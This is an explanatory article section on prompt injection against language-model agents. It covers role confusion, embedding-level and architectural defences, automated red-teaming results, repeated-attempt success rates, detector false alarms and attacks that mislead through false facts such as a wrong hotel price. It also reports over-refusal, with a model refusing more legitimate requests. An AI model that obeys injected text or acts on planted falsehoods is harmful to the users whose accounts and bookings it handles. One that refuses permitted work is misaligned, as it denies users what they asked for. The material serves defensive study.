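Training on ranks works only if the model can tell where each piece of text came from. Chat systems put markers around each message to show its role, but models don't always rely on them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that models internally represented text written like a user's message as 76 to 88 per cent "user" even when it carried the markers of tool output.

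The standard transformer makes this confusion possible because a word starts with the same vector wherever it comes from. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) describes such a model formally. If $s$ is the trusted text, $u$ the untrusted text and $E$ the function that turns words into vectors, the model's choice of action depends only on

$$E(s \,\|\, u),$$

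where $\|$ means that one text follows the other. Suppose a developer writes "Summarise the article. Write in rhyme." In a second case, the developer writes only the first sentence and the article supplies the other. Without markers, the two inputs are identical, so the model must treat them identically. Markers that outsiders can't type make the inputs different, but the model still has to learn to use that difference.

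*ASIDE* (2025) changes the starting vectors. The same word gets one vector in an instruction and another in data, so its role is available from the first layer. The system's designer assigns these roles, for example by labelling all external files as data. That would suit the encyclopedia article, but a single label doesn't fit a README file that contains both facts and instructions the user wants the model to follow.

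Developers can also enforce the separation outside the model, by keeping untrusted text away from the component that plans actions. According to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026), one such system for groups of cooperating agents blocked every attack in one test. In another test, the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than with separate safeguards on each agent.

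### How well do current models resist?

Models' resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained alongside a range of defending models, which were rewarded for both resisting attacks and completing their original tasks, so refusing everything was a poor strategy. On one set of tests against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human attackers. After OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections.

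For indirect injections, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. Even such a small failure rate can matter when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each attack attempt has a 0.21 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 3 per cent over 15 attempts and 88 per cent over 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, since some attacks hardly ever work and others often do, so tests need to measure repeated attempts directly. The security company Gray Swan did this with 1,810 attacks. It estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, Anthropic reported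 that its Mythos 5 model had achieved the best result to date on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection.

These gains seem to come from specific training, not from greater ability alone. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 runs and found that more capable models were not automatically more resistant. The most effective single defence was adding protective instructions to the prompt, but its effect on the models' usefulness varied.

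One of OpenAI's tests comes close to measuring reading and obeying separately. Agents could reach a simulated message board full of instructions to act improperly. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed its instructions in 52 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27 per cent and never followed the instructions. But the test didn't measure whether Astra could learn anything useful from the board. A fuller test would put a useful fact and an unauthorised instruction in the same document, then count how often a model uses the fact without following the instruction.

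The software developer Simon Willison reported a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an email agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent's prompt listed things it must never do in response to an email's contents, such as revealing passwords or running code, but left it free to use the emails as information. Willison still advises against using such agents where a successful prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

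### False alarms

A separate detector can screen text before the model reads it, but harmless text often sets it off. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that detectors at their normal settings flagged about a fifth of harmless tool outputs. One gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change. When the detectors were adjusted to flag only 1 per cent of harmless outputs, they missed almost every output that contained injected instructions.

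Attacks may be rare, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose one tool output in 1,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 80 per cent of injections but also flags 20 per cent of harmless outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 19,980, or about 250 false alarms for every injection it caught.

Developers publish much less about how often a resistant model ignores instructions it should follow. *GPT-Red* reports tests for excessive refusal and finds no harm, but gives no rates. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more legitimate requests in cybersecurity-related coding tests. Those were refusals of user requests, so they don't show whether the model also ignores legitimate guidance in documents.

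### False facts that contain no instruction

An attacker can mislead a model without giving it an instruction. Suppose the altered encyclopedia article doesn't mention rhyme but gives the wrong population for Warsaw. The model can follow the instruction hierarchy correctly and still put the false figure in its summary. The false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's test contained no instructions either, and models that saw only the document usually relied on them.

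False facts can also change what an agent does. If a user asks for the cheaper of two hotels and one web page shows a false price, the agent may book the wrong one. The user authorised the booking, and the page only supplied a number. Keeping the page away from the planning component wouldn't help, because the plan was sound and needed a price. This is a practical concern because Shapira and colleagues found that models give tool results a lot of weight.

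*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that defences built to find instructions inside data will miss attacks that mislead through context. In its test on pairs of professional-looking emails that differed in one clause, Prompt Guard 2, a widely used detector, scored 0.59 at telling the misleading email from the harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Models trained to give tool output a low priority may make the opposite mistake when a user asks them to act on an email, ignoring requests that the user wants carried out.

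Asking the user to confirm important actions helps more against unauthorised instructions than against false facts. A user would probably notice an unexpected request to change an account's security settings. But a user who sees the same false hotel price as the agent has no more reason to doubt it than the agent does, and will probably approve the booking.
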